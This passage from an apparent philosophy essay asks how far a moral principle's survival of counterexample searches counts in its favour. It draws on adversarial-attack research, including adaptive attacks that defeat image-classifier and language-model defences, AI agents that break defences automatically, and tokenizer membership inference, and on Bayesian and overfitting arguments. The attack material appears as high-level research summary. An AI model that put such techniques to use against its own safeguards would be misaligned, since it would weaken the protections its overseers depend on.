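By 2020 nearly all authors were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, whereas almost none had done so in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all thirteen recent defences they chose, using simpler attacks than the defences' designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, so a search described as adaptive may not be.

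Tramèr and colleagues also thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI agents could already manage some of them. One agent broke 75% of a set of defences resembling homework exercises but only 13% of real ones, while a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Because rankings can reverse like this, estimating searchers' detection rates by trying them on principles already known to be false may favour the wrong searcher if those principles are too easy to refute.

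The pattern has continued with newer systems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to get past 12 defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations of AI agents still assume a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can adapt.

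An example from privacy research shows how a search can be too weak or too narrow. A tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, for a language model. Developers build it from a large sample of text, and strings that occur often enough in the sample become tokens. An outsider can therefore sometimes work out from the rare tokens whether the sample included a particular website. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) measures the success of such attacks by AUC. This is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a website from the sample than to one outside it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

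One defence removes the most revealing tokens. It cut the AUC to 0.548 for an attacker who didn't adapt, but the AUC rose to 0.653 when the attacker reweighted the same clues. The AUC reached 0.694 when the attacker instead looked for traces of the removal, since text that used those tokens now breaks into smaller fragments. Another defence limits how much each website can contribute to the tokenizer. It held the AUC to 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, but the AUC was 0.725 with 200,000, a realistic size for a working system. Jain and colleagues studied only one type of tokenizer and one collection of websites, and they don't claim that better defences are impossible.

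### Aiming a search at the consent principle

Research on moral judgment also often uses fixed sets of cases. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used more than 600 trolley problems to study how language models reason. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit several workers unless someone diverts it onto a track with fewer. Fränken and colleagues explain that philosophers devised such dilemmas because the major moral theories disagree about them, which makes them useful for comparing theories. But the consent principle could survive all of these problems unchanged, because the people on the tracks, like the residents in the story about Noor's park, normally haven't agreed to anything.

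An adaptive searcher takes the principle's wording one phrase at a time and looks for a case that satisfies that phrase but lacks whatever usually makes consent matter. For example, the words "has given" lead the searcher to the slavery contract.

Suppose the judges reject that case because they think no competent adult would sign. The searcher's next case should keep the irrevocable consent, which made the case seem troubling, without the extreme bargain that let the defender dismiss it. For example, a healthy volunteer joins a study of isolation and agrees to spend a week alone in a sealed room. She also agrees in writing that the researchers should ignore any request to leave. On the third day she calmly asks to leave, and they keep the door locked.

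Sensible people do volunteer for demanding studies, so it is much harder to call her incompetent. If the judges find that the researchers wrong her, the principle fails on a far more ordinary case than Mill's. If they side with the researchers, perhaps because a week is short and the study is valuable, the searcher can lengthen the stay or make the study pointless and see whether the verdict changes.

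A record of past attempts doesn't guarantee this kind of learning. Drucker and Mahowald showed models every earlier counterexample and repair in some chains, and only the current definition in others. For Opus 4.5, about 35% of the counterexamples were valid with the record and 36% without it. Presumably a searcher also has to work out why a case failed.

A searcher can also miss a counterexample because of the format of the cases. People often preferred the options that Choi and colleagues added, and a searcher who writes only two-option dilemmas never finds out how anyone would judge an act when something better was possible. Suppose a building firm offers an experienced roofer a well-paid job without a safety harness, and he understands the risk and accepts. If the firm's only alternative is not to hire him, judges may well say that hiring him wrongs nobody. But if the firm has a spare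 harness in the van and doesn't bother to offer it, some judges will say that the firm wrongs him, even though he has consented to exactly the same work.

### Does the view prove too much?

Defenders of corroboration can reply that no searcher can examine every case, so the complaint that there are places left to look applies to every moral principle and scientific theory. If that were enough to make survival worthless, no principle or theory could earn credit by passing a test. Pigliucci reacted similarly to Ballantyne's missing philosophers, asking "so what?", since we can only answer the objections that real people raise.

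This reply succeeds against the sweeping version of the view, as the history of image classifiers shows. One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined was adversarial training, in which developers train the program on altered images until it classifies them correctly. Its inventors had claimed only partial protection, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute that claim. In one standard test, the program still classified about 47% of the images correctly under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the method as robust in practice, though it works poorly for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack outside its training. Adversarial training survived the same style of testing that defeated most defences, which is evidence about the defence as well as the attackers.

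The view is useful only if it identifies which untested cases are likely to matter. Security researchers make this easier by stating a threat model, which sets out what an attacker may know and do. Athalye and colleagues ask that a defence withstand future attacks as well as known ones, but only within its threat model. Supporters of a moral principle could likewise state which cases it is meant to cover and which kinds they have searched. A critic would then have to find a gap within that range, such as a word in the principle that no case has tested, or a feature that all the cases happen to share. "In every case so far, the person could still change his mind" is a good objection, unlike "Somebody might think of something", because a searcher can immediately look for a case in which he can't.

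### Where the comparison with defences breaks down

A defence, like an unbroken cipher, has to hold against people who will keep attacking it, so an untested attack matters because somebody may use it. The truth of a moral principle doesn't depend on who attacks it, and a counterexample makes it false even if nobody ever finds one. If a principle serves only as a guide, a contrived exception may never matter, because ordinary situations aren't designed to exploit its weak points, though people sometimes create situations that are. A buyer's lawyer could draft a slavery contract to satisfy every word of the consent principle, and if courts relied on the principle, it would face adversaries much as a defence does.

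The failure of all thirteen defences also doesn't show that a similar share of surviving moral principles are false. Researchers already knew that ordinary image classifiers had adversarial examples, and each defence was an attempt to remove them, so they had good reason to expect many defences to fail. Particularists would likewise expect every moral principle to have a counterexample, but others have no comparable reason to think so.

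It is also much easier to tell when an attack on an image classifier has worked. The attacker starts with a picture of a dog, changes it imperceptibly and checks whether the program still labels it a dog. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks and defences, argues that the newer problems involving language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. Moral counterexamples are even harder to evaluate, because there is no label to check the judges against. If they say that the researchers did not wrong the volunteer in the sealed room, the searcher may not have found a counterexample, or she may have found one that the judges did not recognise.

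## The view that the verdicts are the weak point

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept a counterexample that is not genuine. Suppose a searcher in Victorian London had tested the consent principle on two men who freely become lovers. Many judges of the time would probably have said that each man corrupts the other and so wrongs him. The principle implies that neither man wrongs the other, and most people in Britain today would agree. The Victorian judges would have rejected the principle over a case in which it gives the right answer.

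Timothy Williamson (2024), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, argues that philosophers may well have rejected true theories because of mistaken counterexamples. His opening chapter, *Heuristics* (drafted in 2023), compares convincing but mistaken counterexamples to fool's gold. If they are common, a true principle can fail a search for counterexamples. Surviving the search is also weaker evidence for a principle, because the same people judge whether each counterexample succeeds.

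### Rules of thumb behind the verdicts

A heuristic is a quick way of answering a question that works often enough to be useful. For example, people sniff food to check whether it has gone bad, although food can go bad without smelling. Williamson thinks many verdicts on cases come from heuristics that people don't know they are using, so the verdicts feel like plain facts.

One of his examples is the rule that small changes don't matter. If we read that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him, we assume that she slapped him in London. The assumption is nearly always right, because one step rarely takes anyone out of London. But if we apply the rule repeatedly, we have to conclude that no number of steps could take anyone out of London.

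A searcher can run into this problem with the volunteer in the sealed room. Suppose the judges think the researchers do no wrong in holding her to the week she agreed to. An extra minute seems too short to matter, so they would say the same if she had agreed to a week and a minute. The searcher could lead them to accept ten years by adding a minute at a time. A searcher who started with ten years, which they would surely condemn, could lead them to condemn a week by removing a minute at a time. Real judges would probably refuse to go along at some point, but that point might depend on where the searcher started.

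People also tend to treat reasons like weights on a scale, assuming that two reasons for doing something make a stronger case than one. Williamson shows that this assumption can be false. Someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random, and we bet on whether it is even. A reliable informant tells us that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, which makes "even" 75% likely. Another tells us that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which on its own also makes "even" 75% likely. Each report is a good reason to bet on "even", but together they show that the number is 7. Williamson connects this with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality. A court that adds up discrimination against black people and discrimination against women may miss a wrong done specifically to black women.

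### Why checking again may not help

Williamson's draft second chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), borrows the term "error-fragile" from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2014). A method is error-fragile if a single mistake can do lasting damage. Philosophers who drop a theory for good after accepting one counterexample may discard the true theory because of one mistaken verdict.

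Scientists guard against bad observations by having other laboratories repeat an experiment. Similarly, a verdict in philosophy normally becomes standard only if most people working on the subject find it convincing. This removes individual mistakes but not the errors of a heuristic that everybody shares. Williamson compares such errors to a hidden flaw in an experiment's design, which produces the same wrong reading in every laboratory. Thinking harder about the case won't help either if people still use the same heuristic. For example, Victorian judges who searched their consciences about the two lovers might only have become more certain of their verdict.

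### Overfitting

Williamson's other main idea comes from statistics. If a scientist has measured a quantity n times, she can always find an equation with n adjustable numbers whose curve passes through all n points. But some of the measurements are probably wrong, and the curve fits those too.

Suppose that y always equals x, but a scientist who doesn't know this measures y at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 1, 2, 3 and, by mistake, 5. The simplest polynomial that fits all four points is

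y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/6

At x = 10 it predicts 94, when the true value is 10. If she adds a correct measurement at x = 5 and fits a new curve through all five points, the prediction changes to −410. The best-fitting straight line misses some of the points, but it predicts 12.5 from the original four measurements and 10.9 from all five. The curves pass through every point, so they give her no reason to suspect the mistaken reading, but it lies further from the five-point line than any other reading, which gives her a reason to check it.

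Scientists call this overfitting, and they call the adjustable parts of a model its degrees of freedom. Moral philosophers run the same risk when they repair a principle after every counterexample. A Victorian defender of the consent principle might have added "unless the act is against nature" to accommodate the verdict on the two lovers. If contraception is against nature, the new wording would imply that spouses wrong each other by using it. If the judges disagreed with that, he could add an exception to the exception. After enough rounds the principle would match every verdict on record, true or false, and its success on those cases would show only that he had been willing to keep revising it.

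Audrey Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, finds a similar pattern in Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant held that we must always treat the humanity in any person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle does not distinguish between men and women and seems to condemn unequal marriages, but Kant also claimed that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers treats that claim as an extra parameter, which fits the theory to the common verdict at the time, that such marriages were acceptable. Powers does not suggest that Kant reasoned this way. The addition also makes the theory permit inequality between men and women in pay and public life. Without this addition, the clash between Kant's principle and the common verdict might have led him to doubt the verdict.

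An adaptive search may expose a principle that someone has patched to fit old cases, much as an overfitted curve usually misses the next few points. But Williamson notes that the old curve can keep fitting if the errors are very systematic. If the judges reach their verdicts on new cases through the same prejudice or heuristic as before, a principle that encodes it will continue to match them. Such a principle could survive a search that a true principle would fail.

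Length alone does not prove overfitting. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, Kit Fine defends a theory of meaning that Williamson accuses of overfitting. Fine argues that the element Williamson objects to is fixed, like the speed of light, and not adjusted to suit the data. Williamson replies in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026) that theorists can also overfit with fixed quantities if they don't know the values, and that overfitting comes in degrees. By that standard, one exception that a philosopher states at the outset and never changes is much less suspicious than a tenth exception added after the tenth counterexample.

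### Keeping the principle and giving up the verdict

If verdicts can be wrong, we should sometimes reject the verdict and keep the theory. The standard test case is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which many philosophers once held. In 1963 Edmund Gettier imagined a man, Smith, who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was justified and true, but most people say that he did not know it, and most philosophers gave up the theory.

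Brian Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, thinks philosophers may have been too quick to give up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He wants a theory to agree with most of our intuitions, avoid unacceptable consequences, use concepts that matter elsewhere and be simple. A theory that does badly on the first test can still be the best overall. Some counterexamples count for less because the case is bizarre, the intuition is weak, or we can explain why people would have the intuition even if it were false. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work suggests that it is voluntary, but that saying so sounds odd because we normally raise the question only when we suspect someone of doing wrong.

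Weatherson points out that moral philosophers already tolerate counterexamples. Utilitarianism implies that it is sometimes right to punish an innocent person, and few people think this is enough to refute it. Daniel Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, calls philosophers who accept such consequences for the sake of a simple theory "bullet biters". Their best argument is that a theory flexible enough to fit any judgment doesn't explain the judgments it fits.

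A defender of the consent principle could argue in the same way that one strange contract should not outweigh the principle's success in explaining our verdicts on surgery, boxing and gambling. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the sealed room raises the same difficulty without being strange. Weatherson himself also ends by describing how a counterexample can undermine a theory's claim to simplicity. The philosopher Peter Klein suggested to him that Gettier's cases show that "justified true belief" covers two kinds of belief, those whose justification is connected with their truth and those that are true by luck. The slavery contract may likewise show that "has given consent" covers both consent that a person can still withdraw and consent that he can't. If only one of these makes an act harmless, the principle is less simple than its wording suggests.

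Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, approaches the matter through logic. Philosophers often argue that if a theory T is true, a certain verdict J must be correct, and that since J is not correct, T is false. Mizrahi says that they have left out an assumption, A, that verdicts on imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth. With that assumption added, the argument runs:

If T and A, then J. Not J. Therefore, either not T or not A.

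Copernicus's opponents overlooked an assumption of this kind. They argued that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them shift. They were assuming that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye.

Every test relies on some assumption, so this point alone would not protect a moral principle. A failed test counts against a theory only if we have more reason to trust the assumption than the theory. Mizrahi accepts evidence from Galileo's telescope because Galileo first gave people reason to trust it, and he thinks nobody has done the same for verdicts on cases. Robert Cummins, whose argument Weatherson discusses, observed that we can check a telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain and then going to look at the mountain, but that we have no comparable check on intuition. Ernest Sosa replied that we have no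 independent check on perception as a whole either, and we trust it anyway. Weatherson answers that we can at least check sight against touch. If Mizrahi is right, a principle's survival shows as little as its failure, because a verdict that agrees with a principle supports it only if verdicts of that kind are reliable.

### Why a true principle may fail a strong search

A true principle has no genuine counterexamples, so the only way to defeat it is to find a case that the judges get wrong. An adaptive search is well suited to this because the searcher keeps changing the details until the judges give an answer that contradicts the principle. The attacks on image classifiers work in a similar way, with a program in place of the judges. The searcher may not realise that she is exploiting the judges' mistakes, because a false verdict can feel as compelling as a true one.

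A search's false-alarm rate is the chance that it rejects a principle that has no genuine counterexample. Even if the judges are right about each case most of the time, this rate rises with the number of cases, and it rises faster if the searcher picks cases that tend to mislead the judges. We should therefore expect a strong enough search to reject even a true principle, unless the judges hardly ever make mistakes or have some way to correct them.

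On this view, it is slightly suspicious when a principle survives with no accepted counterexamples. The judges may be too lenient toward the principle and reject good counterexamples along with bad ones. The principle may be too flexible to refute, like a consent principle whose defenders can always adjust the meaning of "competent". Or the judges may share the mistake behind the principle. "Sex outside marriage always wrongs somebody" could have survived a very thorough search in Victorian London.

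Organisers can test whether judges are too lenient by secretly including some counterexamples that plainly succeed against other principles. They can test whether defenders are evasive by making them write down what the principle implies about each case before the judges see it. A mistake that the judges share is much harder to detect, because they would check for it using the same faulty verdicts.

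Surviving the search is still some evidence that a principle is true, as long as false principles fail more often than true ones. A searcher can also reduce false alarms by counting only cases where the verdict is very clear, but she will then miss genuine counterexamples that are subtle or unfamiliar.

### Reasons to trust the verdicts

Williamson is not a sceptic about verdicts. He cites experiments which found that philosophers' verdicts on most imaginary cases were fairly close to other people's, once the experimenters had checked that everybody understood the story. Later, larger studies did not confirm early reports that verdicts on Gettier's cases varied with ethnicity and gender. This agreement weakens Mizrahi's suggestion that such verdicts are probably idiosyncratic. But people would also agree if they all used the same faulty heuristic, so their agreement does not guard against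 the errors that worry Williamson most.

His better argument is that a heuristic common to all humans has probably lasted because it usually gives correct answers. Optical illusions do not lead us to distrust our eyes in general. The argument works well for judgments about where food is or whether someone has left London, since people who get these wrong suffer for it. It is weaker for moral verdicts, since a habit of excusing harm to outsiders could spread because it benefits the group, whether or not the harm is excusable.

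Others think Williamson concedes too much when he treats verdicts as data that may be false. He had earlier held that a person's evidence consists of what she knows, so evidence is never false. Greco's 2025 review, *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, prompted a discussion on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025). One reader there praised Greco for stressing the tension between the two positions, and added that the distinction between "evidence" and "data" plays no real role in science or everyday life.

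If we know that the buyer wrongs the man who wants to leave, the consent principle is false, however simple it is. If we only have a strong impression that the buyer wrongs him, the principle's simplicity might justify keeping it. Williamson can agree that people know many verdicts to be true, but he would add that they can't always tell those from the false ones by how obvious they seem.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, doubts that bare intuition matters much. Philosophers who present a counterexample usually give reasons for their verdict and start from judgments their opponents already share. Mill, for instance, gave an argument against the slavery contract that critics can examine. Reasons make some errors easier to find, but the Victorian judges also had reasons, and a person can invent reasons for a verdict that came from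 a heuristic.

### Can a defender save any principle this way?

If a theory's defender may dismiss some verdicts, nothing seems to stop him from dismissing all the inconvenient ones. Weatherson sets two limits. A theory may reform our intuitions but not overthrow most of them, and its defender may not argue that the counterexamples must be mistaken because the theory is true.

According to Williamson, anyone who wants to rescue the old theory of knowledge by blaming a heuristic must identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict on Gettier's cases. They must also explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this, and he thinks the theory is false for other reasons too.

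To meet these demands, a defender of the consent principle might say that we rely on the rule "if someone is begging to leave and another person won't let him, he is being wronged". This rule is nearly always right, and it would produce the verdicts on both the slavery contract and the sealed room. We could test whether people apply it so crudely by asking them about Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sang. Most people presumably think the crew did him no wrong. If so, their verdict on the slavery contract depends on something more than a man begging to leave, and the defender has not explained it away. He would also have to show that the contract really wrongs nobody, since a crude rule can still give the right answer.

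### From knowledge and logic to ethics

Most of Williamson's examples concern vagueness, conditional sentences, belief and truth. In those areas he can often show that a heuristic leads to a contradiction, so at least one of its results must be false. Moral verdicts seldom contradict each other outright. Many people would divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five workers, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. Those verdicts conflict only if we add the moral claim that the difference between diverting and pushing doesn't matter.

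Another reader on Leiter's blog argued that a theory of language should explain a stable pattern in how competent speakers use a word, not dismiss it as a mistake. This is plausible for language, because usage helps determine what words mean, but much less plausible for ethics if moral truth does not depend on opinion. As Weatherson notes, slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. Cohnitz points out that unreliable intuitions are a serious problem only for philosophers who use them as evidence of independent facts, not for those who seek a reflective equilibrium and expect to revise some of their verdicts.

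The case for simplicity is also somewhat weaker in ethics. Scientists prefer simple curves largely because simple curves have predicted new measurements better. Powers notes that a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but nobody can check in the same way whether it is right to divert the trolley. Powers therefore allows simplicity only to break ties between otherwise equal moral theories, and suggests that philosophers set rules for which kinds of case should lead them to revise a theory.

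A philosopher who distrusts both the principle and the verdicts can also suspend judgment. A third reader on Leiter's blog compared such a philosopher to a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but has not yet heard of any other geometry. She need not accept Euclid's system just because it is the simplest one she knows. Likewise, someone who finds the slavery contract troubling but knows of no better principle can leave the question open while she looks for one.

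## How much survival should change belief

How much survival should raise our belief in a principle depends on how plausible the principle was beforehand and on the search's detection rate (d) and false-alarm rate (f). People who disagree about what survival shows can often accept the same calculation and disagree only about which numbers to use.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose we have 100 moral principles and think that 20 of them are true, meaning they have no genuine counterexample. We test them all with a search that has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. We wrongly reject 2 of the 20 true principles, so 18 survive. We reject 72 of the 80 false ones, so 8 survive. Of the 26 survivors, 18 are true, so surviving the search should raise our confidence in a principle from 20% to about 69%.

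Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any numbers. Let T mean that the principle is true and S that it survives. Then

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

P(not T | S) = P(S | not T) × P(not T) / P(S)

If we divide the first line by the second, P(S) cancels. The left side becomes the odds that the principle is true after it survives, and P(T) / P(not T) is the odds beforehand. A true principle survives unless there is a false alarm, so P(S | T) is 1 − f. A false one survives only if the search misses its counterexamples, so P(S | not T) is 1 − d. Therefore

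odds after survival = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, surviving the search multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. If the principle fails, the odds are multiplied by f/d instead. Each calculation in the table starts from 20%, and the figures are illustrative.

| Search | d | f | Factor for survival | Belief after survival | Belief after failure |
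|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong search, reliable judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Weak search, reliable judges | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 24% | 8% |
| Strong search, unreliable judges | 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 | 33% | 19% |

People who think that survival corroborates a principle are assuming something like the top row. Those who think survival is mainly evidence about the searcher expect most real searches to resemble the middle row, and those who distrust verdicts expect the bottom row. When judges are unreliable, failure is almost no evidence that a principle is false, because 94 of the 100 principles fail, including 18 of the 20 true ones.

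The factor falls below 1 if the judges' shared prejudices make f greater than d. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.8, survival lowers our belief in the principle from 20% to 9%.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober treats unsuccessful searches in much the same way, comparing how probable the empty result is on each hypothesis. He uses Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with wide holes. The net brings up only large fish whether or not the lake contains small ones, so the catch is no evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, if a search for counterexamples never includes cases of irrevocable consent, finding none is no evidence that such cases contain no counterexamples.

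In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when we strongly expected to find some. Scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence that they had little hope of finding. The formula can allow for this, since survival supports a principle whenever d is greater than f. But the support is weak when d is low. Brewer instead thinks such appeals are justified because they help researchers investigate related assumptions. Likewise, a search that finds no counterexamples may be most useful for prompting critics to ask what kinds of case it left out.

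### More cases, more false alarms

Suppose the judges wrongly accept, as counterexamples, 1% of the cases in which the principle gives the right answer, and that their mistakes are independent. A true principle then survives n cases with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 cases and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The detection rate rises too. If a false principle gives the wrong answer in 1% of cases and judges recognise 90% of those, they will accept about 1.9% of all cases as counterexamples, roughly half of them by mistake. After 100 cases, the chance of rejecting a false principle (d) is about 0.85 and the chance of rejecting a true one (f) is about 0.63, so survival raises our belief from 20% to 38%. After 1,000 cases, both rates exceed 99.99%, so almost every principle fails, and failure leaves our belief at about 20%.

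In theory, the rare principle that survives 1,000 cases would deserve great confidence, because the factor is more than 8,000. But survival would be so surprising that we should suspect the judges. If there is even a 1% chance that they reject every counterexample, the factor falls to about 1.004, and survival is almost no evidence for the principle. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar problem in software testing. Under some cautious prior beliefs, a long run of successful tests eventually lowers confidence in a program, because it suggests that the test results are not independent.

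Judges therefore have to become more accurate in proportion to the number of cases searched. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10%, they can wrongly accept at most about one harmless case in 1,000 as a counterexample if the search has 100 cases, and about one in 10,000 if it has 1,000. For the 410,000 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues generated, the limit would be about one in four million.

These figures assume that judges' mistakes are independent. If 1,000 cases consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, judges who get one case wrong will probably get the other nine in its group wrong too, so a true principle survives about as often as it would survive 100 cases. But the near-copies also add little to the detection rate.

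Sending each accepted counterexample to a second panel would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01% if the two panels' mistakes were independent. But Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so asking again often repeats the mistake.

Iyengar studied systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker prefers. When the system picks at random among accepted answers, its chance of success on a problem cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are right, however many it generates. Other selection methods can also leave a large gap between generating a correct answer and choosing it. One small language model produced a correct answer among its attempts on 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. In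 the example of the false principle, fewer than half of the accepted counterexamples are genuine, and adding cases does not change that.

We should also be more suspicious of counterexamples that appear late in a search. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. When the penalty for accepting a faulty program was high enough, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the compute used. The models solved easy tasks quickly, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. Similarly, searchers soon refute principles with many obvious exceptions. A larger share of the principles that survive 900 cases are true, so a counterexample that judges accept then is more likely to be a mistake.

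*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, also shows that a system that keeps invalid results and learns from them may go on producing the same error. An adaptive searcher who builds on a mistaken counterexample runs that risk. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, treats every objection from an AI checker as a lead for a person to investigate. This reduces false alarms if the person is good at telling real objections from spurious ones, but the paper does not measure how often that judgment is wrong.

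### Choosing a prior

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 20%. With a factor of 9, survival raises a 1% chance to about 8% and a 50% chance to 90%. It doesn't change the view of a particularist who is certain that every exceptionless moral principle is false, because odds of zero remain zero when multiplied by 9.

Popper gave universal laws a probability of zero too, because a law is equivalent to an endless list of claims about particular cases. If each claim has the same probability, less than 1, and is independent of the others, the probability that they are all true approaches zero as the list grows. For example, a principle with a 99.9% chance of being right in each case would have about a 0.005% chance of being right in all 10,000 cases.

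The weak point is the assumption that the cases are independent. If consent is what makes surgery harmless, the same explanation may well cover boxing, so a principle based on consent will tend to hold in both cases or fail in both. Popper replied that assuming such a connection before we have any evidence adds a further hypothesis. That is true, but people who propose a moral principle usually are proposing a common explanation, and it is hard to see why we must give every such explanation a probability of exactly zero.

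Philosophers also disagree about what Popper's argument was meant to refute. Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, takes it as an attack on the Bayesian approach and challenges two of its three assumptions. Rowbottom (2006), in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, replies that Popper's target was the idea that a theory's degree of corroboration is its probability.

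A follower of Popper could report only the factor, (1 − f)/(1 − d), as a summary of how severe the tests were, without stating a prior. This is sensible because readers can then apply their own priors. But the factor still depends partly on prior beliefs, since d depends on which false principles we think likely.

Suppose half of the 80 false principles have common exceptions, which the search detects 90% of the time, and half have rare ones, which it detects 30% of the time. Then 4 of the 40 with common exceptions survive, as do 28 of the 40 with rare ones. The average detection rate is 60%, and survival raises our belief only to 36%. Most of the false principles that survive have rare exceptions, so the next search should look for those instead of repeating the last one.

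### When a proof rules out survival

Sometimes we can show in advance that no principle will survive a thorough search, because the judges' own verdicts are inconsistent. The best-known examples come from population ethics, which asks how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, states five plausible conditions and proves that no ranking meets them all. Roughly, and other things being equal, they are:

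- If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
- A slight gain for one person cannot outweigh reducing a large enough number of people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough people who are worse off still to the same level.
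- For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people in terrible suffering together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

The view that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare violates the last condition. A million people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100 million. A million people at −100 each and 300 million people at 1 each have a total of 200 million, so on this view the second population is better, even though a million people in it are suffering. Other rankings avoid this result but violate some other condition.

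Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. Suppose the judges' verdicts match all five conditions. A search thorough enough to find every conflict would reject every ranking, including the correct one if it exists, so d and f would both be 100%. If a ranking survived, we would know the searchers had missed a case.

The proof assumes that a finite series of slight steps can lead from any level of welfare to any other, an assumption Thornley discusses in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. It needs this assumption because it applies the second and third conditions repeatedly, each time making somebody only slightly worse off, until an excellent life has become a terrible one.

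An example from the philosopher Roger Crisp casts doubt on the assumption. A soul can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. One way to capture this is to rank populations by their total of higher goods, such as love and autonomy, and use lower goods, such as mild pleasure, only to break ties. This ranking meets all five conditions.

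The escape works only for choices whose results are certain. Thornley replaces slight losses of welfare with slight increases in the risk of a loss, and proves that no ranking of uncertain prospects meets the revised conditions, even if welfare does not change in slight steps. *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2025) shows how to extend any impossibility theorem about populations to uncertain prospects. Since real decisions involve uncertainty, anyone who reports that a population principle has survived should say which of these conditions it breaks and why the judges did not object.

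### No exceptions or few exceptions

Claiming that a principle has no counterexamples requires different evidence from claiming that it rarely fails. Software engineers have worked out a similar distinction for programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss the two systems that can shut down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. One has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is so simple that engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults. Long testing without failure supports a claim of reliability, but a claim of perfection needs something closer to a precise specification and a proof.

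Testing a moral principle on random cases can show that it rarely fails, provided the judges are reliable. A principle that fails in one case in 1,000 would survive 3,000 random cases only about 5% of the time. But one that fails in one case in a million would survive them 99.7% of the time.

A method from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the contrast sharper. An assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, considers every complete prior that fits them, and takes the worst answer. Suppose we say only that the consent principle has a 20% chance of having no counterexamples, and nothing about how often it fails if it has some. The chance that the next case is a counterexample is then at worst about 0.7% after the principle survives 100 random cases, and about 0.07% after 1,000. But the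 worst-case probability that it has no counterexamples stays at 20% however many cases it survives, because its exceptions might be too rare for the search to find.

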